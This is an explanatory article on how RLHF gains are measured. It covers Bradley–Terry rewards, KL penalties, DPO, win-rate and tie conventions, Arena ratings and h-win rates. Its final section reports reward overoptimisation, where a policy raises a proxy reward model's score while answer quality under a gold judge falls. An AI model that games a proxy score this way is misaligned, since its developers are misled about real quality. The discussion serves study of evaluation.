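# Measuring how well fine-tuned language models match human preferences, and how the choice of metric changes reported RLHF gains

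## What RLHF changes and who judges the result

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that turns each outcome into a number, and training adjusts the system to increase that number. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a helpful reply or a good summary, so RLHF learns the reward from human feedback, usually from choices between two answers to the same prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the method to two independent 2011 papers on learning from preferences. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

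RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a maths or coding problem. RLHF covers qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact and the right amount of detail, so any measure of improvement depends on a judge.

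The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one from that distribution. RLHF changes those probabilities.

### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" One answer gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other says the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and advises checking a recent source. The participant chose the second answer.

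A pretrained model only continues text, so it is not yet ready to answer questions. In Lambert's example, a large base model completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the name, then drifts into unrelated facts in the style of a web page. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model on good answers that people have written to sample prompts. Training raises the probability of those answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the result is called the SFT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models whose recipe became the standard one.

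The SFT model then produces two answers to the question about South Africa. (The PRISM pair came from two different models, but in the standard recipe both answers come from the SFT model.) A paid labeller reads them and picks one. The practical reason for collecting comparisons is that picking an answer is much easier than writing an ideal one. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per prompt by asking labellers to rank four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The stored label records only the choice, so nobody can tell from one pair whether the labeller cared about the correct name, the caution or the greater length.

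Developers next build the reward model. They take a language model, usually the SFT model, and replace its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train this model on the labelled pairs (from 33,000 prompts, in InstructGPT) until the preferred answers tend to score higher. The trained model can score answers that no person has read.

The last step needs this ability because its prompts, 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, have no human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and samples an answer to each prompt. The reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy's weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty subtracted from the score keeps the policy close to the SFT model. If the reward model scores a correct name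 with a caveat higher than a bare name, the policy becomes more likely to include the caveat, on this question and on others like it. People influence this step only through the reward model.

Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the process. According to Lambert, leading models go through many such rounds.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

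A labeller gives choices and the reward model gives scores. The link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

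A's score minus B's is the natural logarithm of the odds that a labeller picks A. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the labeller picks A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labellers' recorded choices more probable. For each pair of responses, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Training therefore corrects the scores most strongly where they contradict the labeller.

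Since the formula uses only the gaps between scores, the data cannot fix a zero point. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted choice the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a different amount for each prompt also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 2.3 on one prompt and 1.1 on another therefore need not mean that the first answer is better. These shifts do not change the difference between two policies' scores on the same prompts under the same reward model.

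Developers choose the zero point for reward scores by convention, and the conventions differ. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and shifted the scores so that the posters' own summaries averaged zero. A mean reward of 0.5 is therefore 0.5 above the average demonstration in the first project and 0.5 above the average poster's summary in the second.

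The assumption can also hide disagreement among labellers. In its basic form, the model treats them all as sharing one set of scores, but Liu and colleagues point out that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. If half of them strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the fitted gap is zero, just as it would be if none of them had a preference.

### KL divergence: how far the policy has moved

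The penalty in the last training step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers estimate it by sampling answers from the tuned policy and averaging each answer's log-probability under that policy minus its log-probability under the SFT model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to all answers, and it grows as the tuned policy favours answers that the SFT model would rarely give.

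For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. The SFT model gives each a probability of 50%, and after training the policy gives A 80% and B 20%. The KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whether or not A is the better answer.

Policy training maximises the average of the reward minus β times this divergence, where β is set by the developers. Stiennon and colleagues say this penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The reward model's scores become unreliable for answers very different from those, so a policy can keep gaining reward while its answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

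We can calculate the effect of β in the toy case because the objective has an exact solution. Suppose A scores 1 point more than B, and each again starts at 50%. With β at 1, the best policy gives A 73%. With β at 0.5 it gives A 88%, and with β at 0.1 it gives A more than 99.9%. The human choices and the reward model are the same in all three cases.

The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the pretrained base model as an alternative. Two KL figures are comparable only if both are distances from the same model.

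### DPO: the same goal without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs that exact solution backwards. If a reward and a value of β determine the best policy, then a policy and a value of β also determine the reward gaps for which it would be the best. For two answers to one prompt:

r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

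Here π(A) is the probability of answer A under the policy, and π_ref(A) is its probability under the reference model, normally the SFT model. An answer has a high implied reward if training has made it more likely. In the toy example, the policy went from 50/50 to 80/20. With β = 1, this implies a reward gap of 1.39 and, by the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% chance that a labeller prefers A. With β = 0.1, the same policy implies a gap of only 0.14 and a 53% chance.

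DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly to make the recorded choices more probable. For the labelled pair about the South African president, training raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer relative to the other answer, and the update is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the two in the wrong order. There is no separate reward model, and the policy generates no answers during training. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and on the pairs in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues expected that developers would often reuse public datasets, whose answers may come from models other than the one being trained.

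A PPO run comes with a reward model that can score the result, though that model may be a biased judge. DPO skips the separate reward model, so developers have to find another judge or use the stored preference pairs.

### The choices inside a reported gain

Liu and colleagues formally define how strongly one policy is preferred to another as the probability that a judge prefers the first policy's answer to the second's, averaged over prompts and the answers each policy produces. The judge, the prompts and the opposing policy are all choices, and changing any of them changes the result even though the tuned model stays the same.

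The judge can be the training reward model, an independent reward model, a language model instructed to compare answers (an LLM judge), or a person. The training reward model is the cheapest, since it already exists, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that developers may reuse it for evaluation. But training directly optimised its score, so a higher score shows that the optimisation worked, not that people like the answers more. An independent reward model avoids this direct link, though it can share the first one's errors if both learned from similar data. Liu and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard and attribute the spread of LLM judges to its expense.

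Human judgments can depend on who the judges are and what they are asked to prioritise. The labellers for InstructGPT put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, to test whether the gain held beyond the first group.

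The judge may see either freshly generated answers or stored ones. Fresh answers show what the tuned policy writes, but they also depend on the sampling settings. Stiennon and colleagues generated summaries at temperature zero, which means always taking the most probable next token, and a more random setting would have produced different text. Stored answers come from an existing preference dataset, and the test is whether the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. A policy can pass this test even if it generates neither answer.

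A win rate, the share of comparisons that the tuned model wins, also depends on the opponent. Comparing the tuned model with the SFT model isolates the effect of preference training. If the opponent is the pretrained base model instead, the win rate also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning and will usually be higher. Ouyang and colleagues used their largest SFT model as the common opponent because its performance was near the middle of the range. They had picked the final SFT models by reward-model score, so the reward model influenced the opponent too. Stiennon and colleagues used the Reddit posters' own summaries, so their win rate measures the model against human writing.

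The choice of prompts can favour one model over another. Ouyang and colleagues tested on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. But these customers had been writing for earlier InstructGPT models, and their style probably put the untuned GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore ran a second evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts with a human-written summary of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on the judgements.

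Finally, the same evaluation can be reported as a percentage of comparisons won, a rating from 1 to 7, or a number of reward points, and there is no fixed conversion between these units. Stiennon and colleagues asked for separate 7-point ratings of coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, so a rating can refer to any of the four.

### The main metrics

Most of the metrics below evaluate one policy, either alone or against a single opponent. The leaderboard rating applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole models instead of answers, giving each model one score from many pairwise contests. Reward-model accuracy measures the judge rather than the policy. It is easy to confuse with ranking accuracy, which uses the same stored pairs.

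| Metric | Input | Unit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward | Fresh answers, scored by the training reward model | Reward points, with an arbitrary zero | Did training raise the score it aimed at? |
| Mean gold reward | Fresh answers, scored by a separate judge that stands in for human preference | Points on that judge's scale | Does the gain hold under a judge that played no part in training? |
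| Human win rate | Fresh answers from the policy and an opponent, compared by people | Per cent of comparisons | How often do people prefer the tuned model's answer to this opponent's? |
| LLM-judge win rate | The same kind of pairs, compared by a language model | Per cent of comparisons | How often does this judge choose the tuned model's answer? |
| Length-controlled win rate | Pairwise judgements plus the lengths of the answers | Per cent, estimated by regression | What would the win rate be if both answers had the same length? |
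| Mean rating | Single answers, graded by a person or an LLM judge | Points on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7 | How good does the rater find the answers? |
| Leaderboard rating | Pairwise results among many models | Points on a Bradley–Terry scale | Where does the model stand among these rivals? |
| Ranking accuracy | Stored preference pairs and the policy's probabilities for both answers | Per cent of pairs | Does the policy give the preferred answer the higher probability? |
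| Reward-model accuracy | Stored preference pairs and the reward model's scores for both answers | Per cent of pairs | Does the reward model agree with the recorded human choices? |
| KL divergence | Fresh answers and their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model | Nats | How far has the policy moved from its starting point? |

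## Turning judgements into a number: mean reward, win rate and ratings

After a judge has compared the tuned model's answers with an opponent's, researchers have to reduce the verdicts to one number. They can do this in several ways, and the choice can decide whether the tuned model seems to have improved at all.

### The formulas

Below, N is the number of prompts, and dᵢ is the reward of the tuned model's answer to prompt i minus the reward of the opponent's answer.

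The mean reward difference is the average gap, in reward points:

mean reward difference = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

The hard win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the tuned model. If the judge is a reward model, any positive gap counts as a win, however small:

hard win rate = (number of prompts with dᵢ > 0) / N

The expected win rate, or soft win rate, averages probabilities instead of picks:

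expected win rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Here pᵢ is the probability that the judge prefers the tuned model's answer on prompt i. With a reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula gives pᵢ = logistic(dᵢ). With an LLM judge, researchers can read pᵢ from the probabilities the judge assigns to its two possible verdicts.

For a mean grade, the judge marks each answer separately, say from 1 to 7, and needs no opponent:

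mean grade = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

The gain is the tuned model's mean grade minus the comparison model's. This treats a step from 3 to 4 as equal to a step from 6 to 7, which graders may not intend. It can also hide how often each model wins. Suppose the tuned model's grade is 1 point higher on 60 prompts, 3 points lower on 20 and equal on the other 20. The two mean grades are equal, even though the tuned model wins 60 comparisons and loses only 20.

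An Elo-scale rating expresses a win rate p as a distance between two models, in the units of the chess rating system:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 50% corresponds to an Elo gap of 0, 60% to about 70 points and 70% to about 147. The same increase in win rate adds more points the further it is from 50%. Going from 80% to 90% adds about 141 points, twice as much as going from 50% to 60%. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a difference of one reward point corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

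### One training run, three results

In an invented example, the trained model's reward is 0.2 points higher than its opponent's on 90 of 100 prompts and 3 points lower on the other 10.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | On the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard win rate | 90 / 100 | 90% | +382 |
| Expected win rate | 0.9 × 0.550 + 0.1 × 0.047 | about 50% | 0 |
| Mean reward difference | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 3 | −0.12 | −21 |

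The same run is therefore a large win by the hard win rate, a draw by the expected win rate and a small loss by the mean reward. A reward gap of 0.2 gives only a 55% chance that a labeller would pick the tuned answer, but it counts as a full win in the hard win rate. In the expected win rate, each of the 90 small improvements adds 5 percentage points above an even chance and each of the 10 failures subtracts 45, so they cancel. In the mean reward, a failure weighs 15 times as much as an improvement because the size of a loss has no limit.

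The label "win rate" often doesn't specify which version the researchers computed. If they ask one randomly chosen person about each prompt, and people follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, the tuned model will win about 50 of the 100 votes. Single human votes therefore estimate the expected win rate. If the reward model's scores or a large panel's majority vote determine the winner of each pair, the tuned model wins 90, which gives the hard win rate. An LLM judge that always returns the same verdict on a given pair also produces a hard win rate.

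Real training runs show milder versions of this disagreement. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with PPO, discarding samples whose reward looked unreliable, and tried several thresholds for doing so. The mean reward peaked at a threshold of 160 (2.56, against 2.45 at 140). The win rate peaked at 140 (63.5%, against 62.9% at 160). These differences are small and reported without error bars, so they may be noise. At both thresholds, the mean reward and win rate were well above their values without any discarding (2.10 and 57.4%).

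### What to do with ties

Judges do not always pick a winner. Some evaluations allow ties, and many show an LLM judge each pair twice, with the answers in swapped order, which leaves the pair undecided if the two verdicts conflict. Suppose the tuned model wins 40 comparisons, ties 40 and loses 20.

| Tie rule | Calculation | Win rate | On the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 40 / (40 + 20) | 66.7% | +120 |
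| Count each tie as half a win | (40 + 20) / 100 | 60% | +70 |
| Count ties as non-wins | 40 / 100 | 40% | −70 |

In the last row, the tuned model is still ahead, because the opponent's win rate under the same rule is 20%. The tuned model's win rate is below 50%, so readers who take 50% as the break-even point will think it lost. The Elo conversion also wrongly rates it below its opponent, because the conversion assumes that the two win rates add up to 100%.

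Recent papers handle ties differently. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, count ties as half a win. Their judge sees each pair of responses in both orders, and a model wins only if both verdicts favour it. Every other result is a tie. They report win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% over the untuned model on two test sets. In one experiment, Huo and colleagues discard pairs on which the two verdicts conflict, but keep declared ties in the denominator as non-wins.

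Either procedure can give the higher figure, depending on why the 40 comparisons above were undecided. If the judge reversed itself on all 40 when the order changed, the procedure of Jindal and colleagues gives 60% and that of Huo and colleagues gives 66.7%. If the judge called all 40 ties, the figures are 60% and 40%. To compare two papers, a reader needs the raw counts of wins, ties and losses, and the number of discarded pairs.

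When ties count as half a win, each extra tie pulls the win rate towards 50%. Jindal and colleagues also combined two LLM judges, recording a win only when both preferred the same model in both orders. The win rate was 65.9% with one judge and 63.8% with the other, but fell to 63.1% when they were combined because their disagreements became ties.

Dropping ties also gives more weight to prompts that produce clear winners. Suppose a model wins 10 and ties 90 of 100 coding prompts, then wins 40 and loses 60 of 100 chat prompts. With ties dropped, it scores 100% on coding and 40% on chat, but only 45% on the pooled set, because just 10 of the 110 remaining comparisons are from coding. If each tie counts as half a win, the scores are 55%, 40% and 47.5%, and the pooled score is the average of the other two.

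### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A table of pairwise win rates is hard to read when it covers many models, so leaderboards give each model a single rating instead. The best-known example is Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. It had collected more than 5 million votes by February 2026.

Arena computes its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. Chess federations update ratings after every game. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order makes no difference. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write out the general calculation. Let W(i, j) be the number of times model i beat model j. The fit gives each model a score β, chosen to make this total as large as possible:

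sum over all pairs of W(i, j) × ln[logistic(βᵢ − βⱼ)]

Multiplying each β by 400/ln(10), about 174, converts the scores to the Elo scale. (Xu and colleagues write this step as 400·log₁₀ β, which matches their own formula only if β in that expression means e^β.) The zero point is a convention, as it is for reward scores.

At the best fit, each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, but the predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong. In an invented example, three models are compared with 100 votes per pair. If A beats B 60 times and B beats C 60 times, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C 69 times. If that happens, the ratings reproduce all the votes, with A about 70 points above B and B about 70 above C. If A beats C only 60 times, no set of ratings can reproduce all the votes. The best fit then puts A 47 points above B and B 47 above C, which predicts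 57 wins for A over B and 63 for A over C. These add up to A's actual total of 120, but each is off by 3 votes.

The votes can be fractions. Xu and colleagues ran the fit on an LLM judge's verdicts in three ways: as probabilities, as plain wins and losses, and with probabilities between 47.5% and 52.5% rounded to a tie. Using the probabilities gave the ranking closest to Arena's, but it put only two more of the 190 possible pairs of their 20 models in Arena's order than plain wins and losses did.

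Ranks are a further step away from the votes. In November 2025 LMArena, as the site then called itself, began to publish two figures for each model. The raw rank is the model's position by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst position that the confidence intervals allow:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

worst rank = 1 + number of models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end

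Suppose a model has an interval of 1440–1460 and its rivals have intervals of 1465–1475, 1450–1470, 1430–1445 and 1400–1420. Only one rival is clearly better, so the model's best rank is 2. Three rivals could be better, so its worst rank is 4. The site had previously published only the best rank, which favoured new models with few votes and wide intervals. Later sections cover the scores Arena offers that adjust for answer style, and how easily its ranks shift.

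### A proof in favour of the win rate

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) asked which evaluations a researcher can justify from preference data alone. They considered every rule that computes a single number from a model, a set of prompts, a judge and an opponent, and they imposed two conditions.

Preference-consistency covers the simplest evaluation, in which there is one prompt, the model always gives the same answer and the opponent always gives another. If the judge prefers the model's answer with probability p, the rule must return h(p), where h is some strictly increasing function, so that a higher p always gives a higher score. Without this condition, a model that wrote only disliked answers could score well.

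Under prevalence-consistency, if a model behaves like model 1 30% of the time and like model 2 the other 70%, its number must be 0.3 times model 1's number plus 0.7 times model 2's. The same rule applies to mixtures of two sets of prompts or two opponents. Each answer therefore counts in proportion to how often the model produces it.

The proof builds up from the simplest case. Any evaluation is a mixture of single prompts, single model answers and single opponent answers. Preference-consistency gives each of these combinations the value h(p). Applying prevalence-consistency to the prompts, then to the model's answers, then to the opponent's answers gives each combination a weight equal to its probability. The only rule left is

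score = average of h(P(the judge prefers y to z, given x))

where x is a prompt, y an answer sampled from the model and z an answer sampled from the opponent. Zhang and Ranganath call this an h-win rate. With h(p) = p, it is the expected win rate.

Some common metrics fail the test. A hard win rate judged by a reward model counts a 51% preference the same as a 99% one, so its h is a step function and does not strictly increase. Dropping ties breaks the rule for mixtures, as we saw with the coding and chat prompts. Accuracy on stored preference pairs also fails, because the tuned model may hardly ever write the stored answers.

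The theorem leaves the choice of h open, and that choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge prefers model X to the opponent with probability 70% on every prompt, and prefers model Y to the same opponent with probability 99% on half the prompts and 35% on the rest. X has the higher expected win rate, 70% against 67%. The theorem also allows h to be the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. With this h, Y scores higher, 1.99 against 0.85.

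Under the Bradley–Terry model, mean reward is also an h-win rate, with the logit as h, plus a constant. The log-odds that the judge prefers y to z are exactly r(y) − r(z), so their average is the tuned model's mean reward minus the opponent's. If the opponent is fixed, its mean reward is a constant. Without the Bradley–Terry model, this equality no longer holds, and the preferences no longer determine mean reward.

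That assumption is demanding. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires them to prefer A to C 78% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath's experiments give a hint of when data come close to meeting this requirement. They trained two kinds of judge on each of two datasets: a reward model, which scores answers separately and so builds in the Bradley–Terry assumption, and a judge that reads both answers together. On OpenAssistant data, where annotators ranked whole sets of answers, the reward model was more accurate (82.8% against 80.5%). On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which consist of separate pairs, the judge that read both answers was more accurate (85.2% against 81.4%).

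The choice of h matters less for training when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a policy that always gives a highest-reward answer is then best for every h and against every opponent. Real models fall short of this policy, so h can still change how they rank.

### What one average leaves out

The theorem depends on its conditions, and one of them, prevalence-consistency, is as much a choice about values as about statistics. It gives a failure on one prompt in a thousand a thousandth of the weight in the score. A developer of a medical chatbot may care more about the worst answers than about the average. Measuring the worst 1% of answers is reasonable for that purpose, but the result is not an h-win rate.

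A win rate, like a Bradley–Terry score, can also hide disagreement between people. A 60% win rate could mean that every user prefers the tuned model about 60% of the time, or that half of them prefer it 90% of the time and the other half only 30%. In the second case, it might be better to offer two models or a setting that users can change. Breaking the result down by group and type of prompt would distinguish the two cases, if the researchers recorded who judged what.

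Qualities other than preference are also worth measuring. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard that combines human preference with the factual accuracy of the answers. The theorem doesn't apply to that kind of combination, because it starts from preference data only.

### The opponent can change the order

Every h-win rate is defined against a particular opponent. Changing the opponent can change which of two models scores higher, as well as the size of their scores. This can happen even when the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, because the win rate is averaged over prompts.

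Two models with the same mean reward can have different win rates. Suppose a steady model's answers always have a reward of 1, while an erratic model's answers have a reward of 3 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. Against an opponent with a reward of 0, the steady model wins 73% of the time and the erratic one 61%. Against an opponent with a reward of 3, the steady model wins 12% of the time and the erratic one 26%. Consistency therefore raises the win rate against a weak opponent but lowers it against a strong one, so researchers can change which model ranks higher by changing the opponent.

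A win rate is easier to interpret with another reference point. Jindal and colleagues compared the answers marked as good in their datasets with those of the same untuned model. The good answers had a win rate of 70.1% on the first test set and 61.6% on the second. The tuned model's win rate was 65.9% on the first set, below that of the good answers, and 62.3% on the second, slightly above it.

### When the judge's preferences run in a circle

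Another problem arises if the judge's preferences are not transitive, meaning that it prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. Xu and colleagues tested LLM judges for this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions that normally ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent, GPT-4-Turbo. They compared 20 models with one another, mainly using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge too. The judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities.

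On individual instructions, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive in 8.5% of cases for three models of similar strength and 4.0% for three models far apart in strength. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the share was between 21% and 23% in every group of models. These figures depend heavily on how ties are handled. The researchers treated probabilities between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties, and counted a case as non-transitive if, say, A beat B and B beat C but A only tied with C. Without that tie band, the shares for the three similar models fell to 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

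Cycles in which three models each beat the next disappeared when results were averaged over all instructions. One did appear when the researchers used a single verdict per pair, with the answers in random order. Even with the more careful method, the strengths of the preferences were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so under the Bradley–Terry model GPT-4-Turbo should have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72%, about 33 Elo points more than predicted.

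Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the fixed opponent. Only four models held the same position in every ranking, and on average 61% kept their position between any two rankings. Inconsistent judgements may not explain all of this, because models with uneven answers can swap places even under a perfectly consistent judge, as the steady and erratic models did. Noise can also reorder models that are nearly equal. Whatever the cause, a rank against one opponent is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

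As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and turns the results into ratings with a Bradley–Terry fit. They checked it against Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on human votes. The standard AlpacaEval ranking correlated with Arena's at 0.63 on Kendall's measure, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. The tournament raised this to 0.68, reducing the number of pairs ordered differently from Arena from 35 to 30 out of 190. Correcting for answer length helped much more, cutting the number to 17 with the single opponent and to 13 with the tournament.

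The tournament takes many matches, because a twentieth model has to play 19 others instead of one. Xu and colleagues therefore also designed Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which takes fewer. A new model first plays a random rival and then, after each match, the model with the closest rating that it has not yet played. With 20 models, the new one plays five matches. In the team's tests, SWIM's rankings agreed with Arena's almost as well as the full tournament's did.

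Neither version removes a judge's inconsistencies. As in the three-model example, the fit spreads the contradictions over all the ratings, so each rating depends on the whole pool of models instead of a single opponent. Adding five near-copies of one model to the pool could still shift the other models' ratings. For a study of one tuned model and its SFT model, a direct comparison answers the main question without ratings. Win rates against two or three more opponents of different strength show whether the gain also appears against other models.

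## Scores from a reward model

Mean reward is often the first figure developers see after a training run. It is simple to compute, but its scale differs between studies, and it can rise while the answers get worse.

### Computing a reward gain

To compute a reward gain, researchers sample one answer from the tuned policy and one from the SFT model for each held-out prompt. They score the answers with the reward model and subtract the SFT model's mean score from the tuned policy's.

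Suppose the tuned policy scores 2.3, 0.4 and −1.0 on three prompts, and the SFT model scores 1.1, 0.1 and −0.9. The differences are 1.2, 0.3 and −0.1, so the mean gain is 0.47 points.

Both models have to answer the same prompts, because the reward model's scores have a different arbitrary zero point for each prompt. If it scored every answer to the first prompt 5 points higher, the tuned policy's mean would rise from 0.57 to 2.23, but the gain would stay at 0.47. If only one model had answered that prompt, the extra points would have changed the gain.

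### Why the size of a point varies

The gap between two answers' reward scores depends on the labels and the training, although in theory a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. If labellers would choose A over B 73% of the time but a quarter of the recorded labels are wrong, A wins only 62% of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.47. If the labels have no noise and A always wins, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the gap tends to keep growing until developers stop training. A 2-point gain on one reward model can therefore be a smaller improvement than a 0.5-point gain on another.

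Reporting gains in reward model scores as percentages doesn't help, because the zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% improvement, but adding 1 to every score makes the same rise go from 1.4 to 1.7, a 21% improvement.

Researchers use several adjustments to make rewards easier to compare:

| Adjustment | Calculation | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtract the SFT model's mean reward | Points can still differ in size |
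| Standardising | Divide by the standard deviation of the scores | The result depends on which answers supply the standard deviation |
| Recalibrating | Multiply all scores by the constant that best predicts held-out preferences | The constant may not suit answers unlike the held-out ones |
| Converting to an expected win rate | Apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each gap, then average | Any error in the scale carries over |

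The choice of standard deviation can greatly change the size of a reported gain. If scores for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the average scores for different prompts have a standard deviation of 2, then the pooled standard deviation of all the answers is √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. A gain of 1 point is then 1 within-prompt standard deviation, or 0.45 pooled standard deviations. The within-prompt figure is easier to interpret because the pooled figure includes arbitrary offsets between prompts.

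Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the first three adjustments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because they were tracking two kinds of reward model at once and needed the scores on comparable scales.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

Gao and colleagues studied how the quality of answers changes as a policy is optimized for a reward model's score. Human judges would have had to provide a huge number of labels, so the researchers used a large reward model instead, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.

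The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

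They then optimised against each proxy by two methods, PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm) and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy reward becomes the output. The researchers also recorded the gold reward throughout, though neither method used it. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

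An example with four answers shows how this can happen. Ranked by proxy reward from worst to best, the answers have gold rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 2. A random answer has an average gold reward of 1.5. Best-of-2 averages 2.17 and best-of-3 averages 2.25, but best-of-4 always picks the answer with the highest proxy reward, which has a gold reward of 2. Gao and colleagues computed their averages in the same way, over all subsets of one large pool of answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for best-of-n. In a pool of N answers, the one with the i-th lowest proxy reward gets the weight C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

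Results for a single prompt are much less regular than the averages. One prompt that Gao and colleagues used was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 gave "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 gave a confused answer about tornadoes, which raised the proxy reward to 0.90 and lowered the gold reward to −0.34. At 30,000 samples the output was an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model only stands in for human judges, and here it scored potholes above the correct answer.

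Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes of the gap between the two rewards, the simplest of which is noise. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, choosing answers with high proxy rewards also favors answers whose errors happen to be high. If the gold reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, each point of proxy gain brings only half a point of gold gain on average. Noise therefore inflates the proxy gain from the start, but it can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls. The researchers attribute that fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

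Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence, with no measurable improvement in gold reward. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. Anyone who plotted only proxy reward would have concluded that the penalty improved the policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

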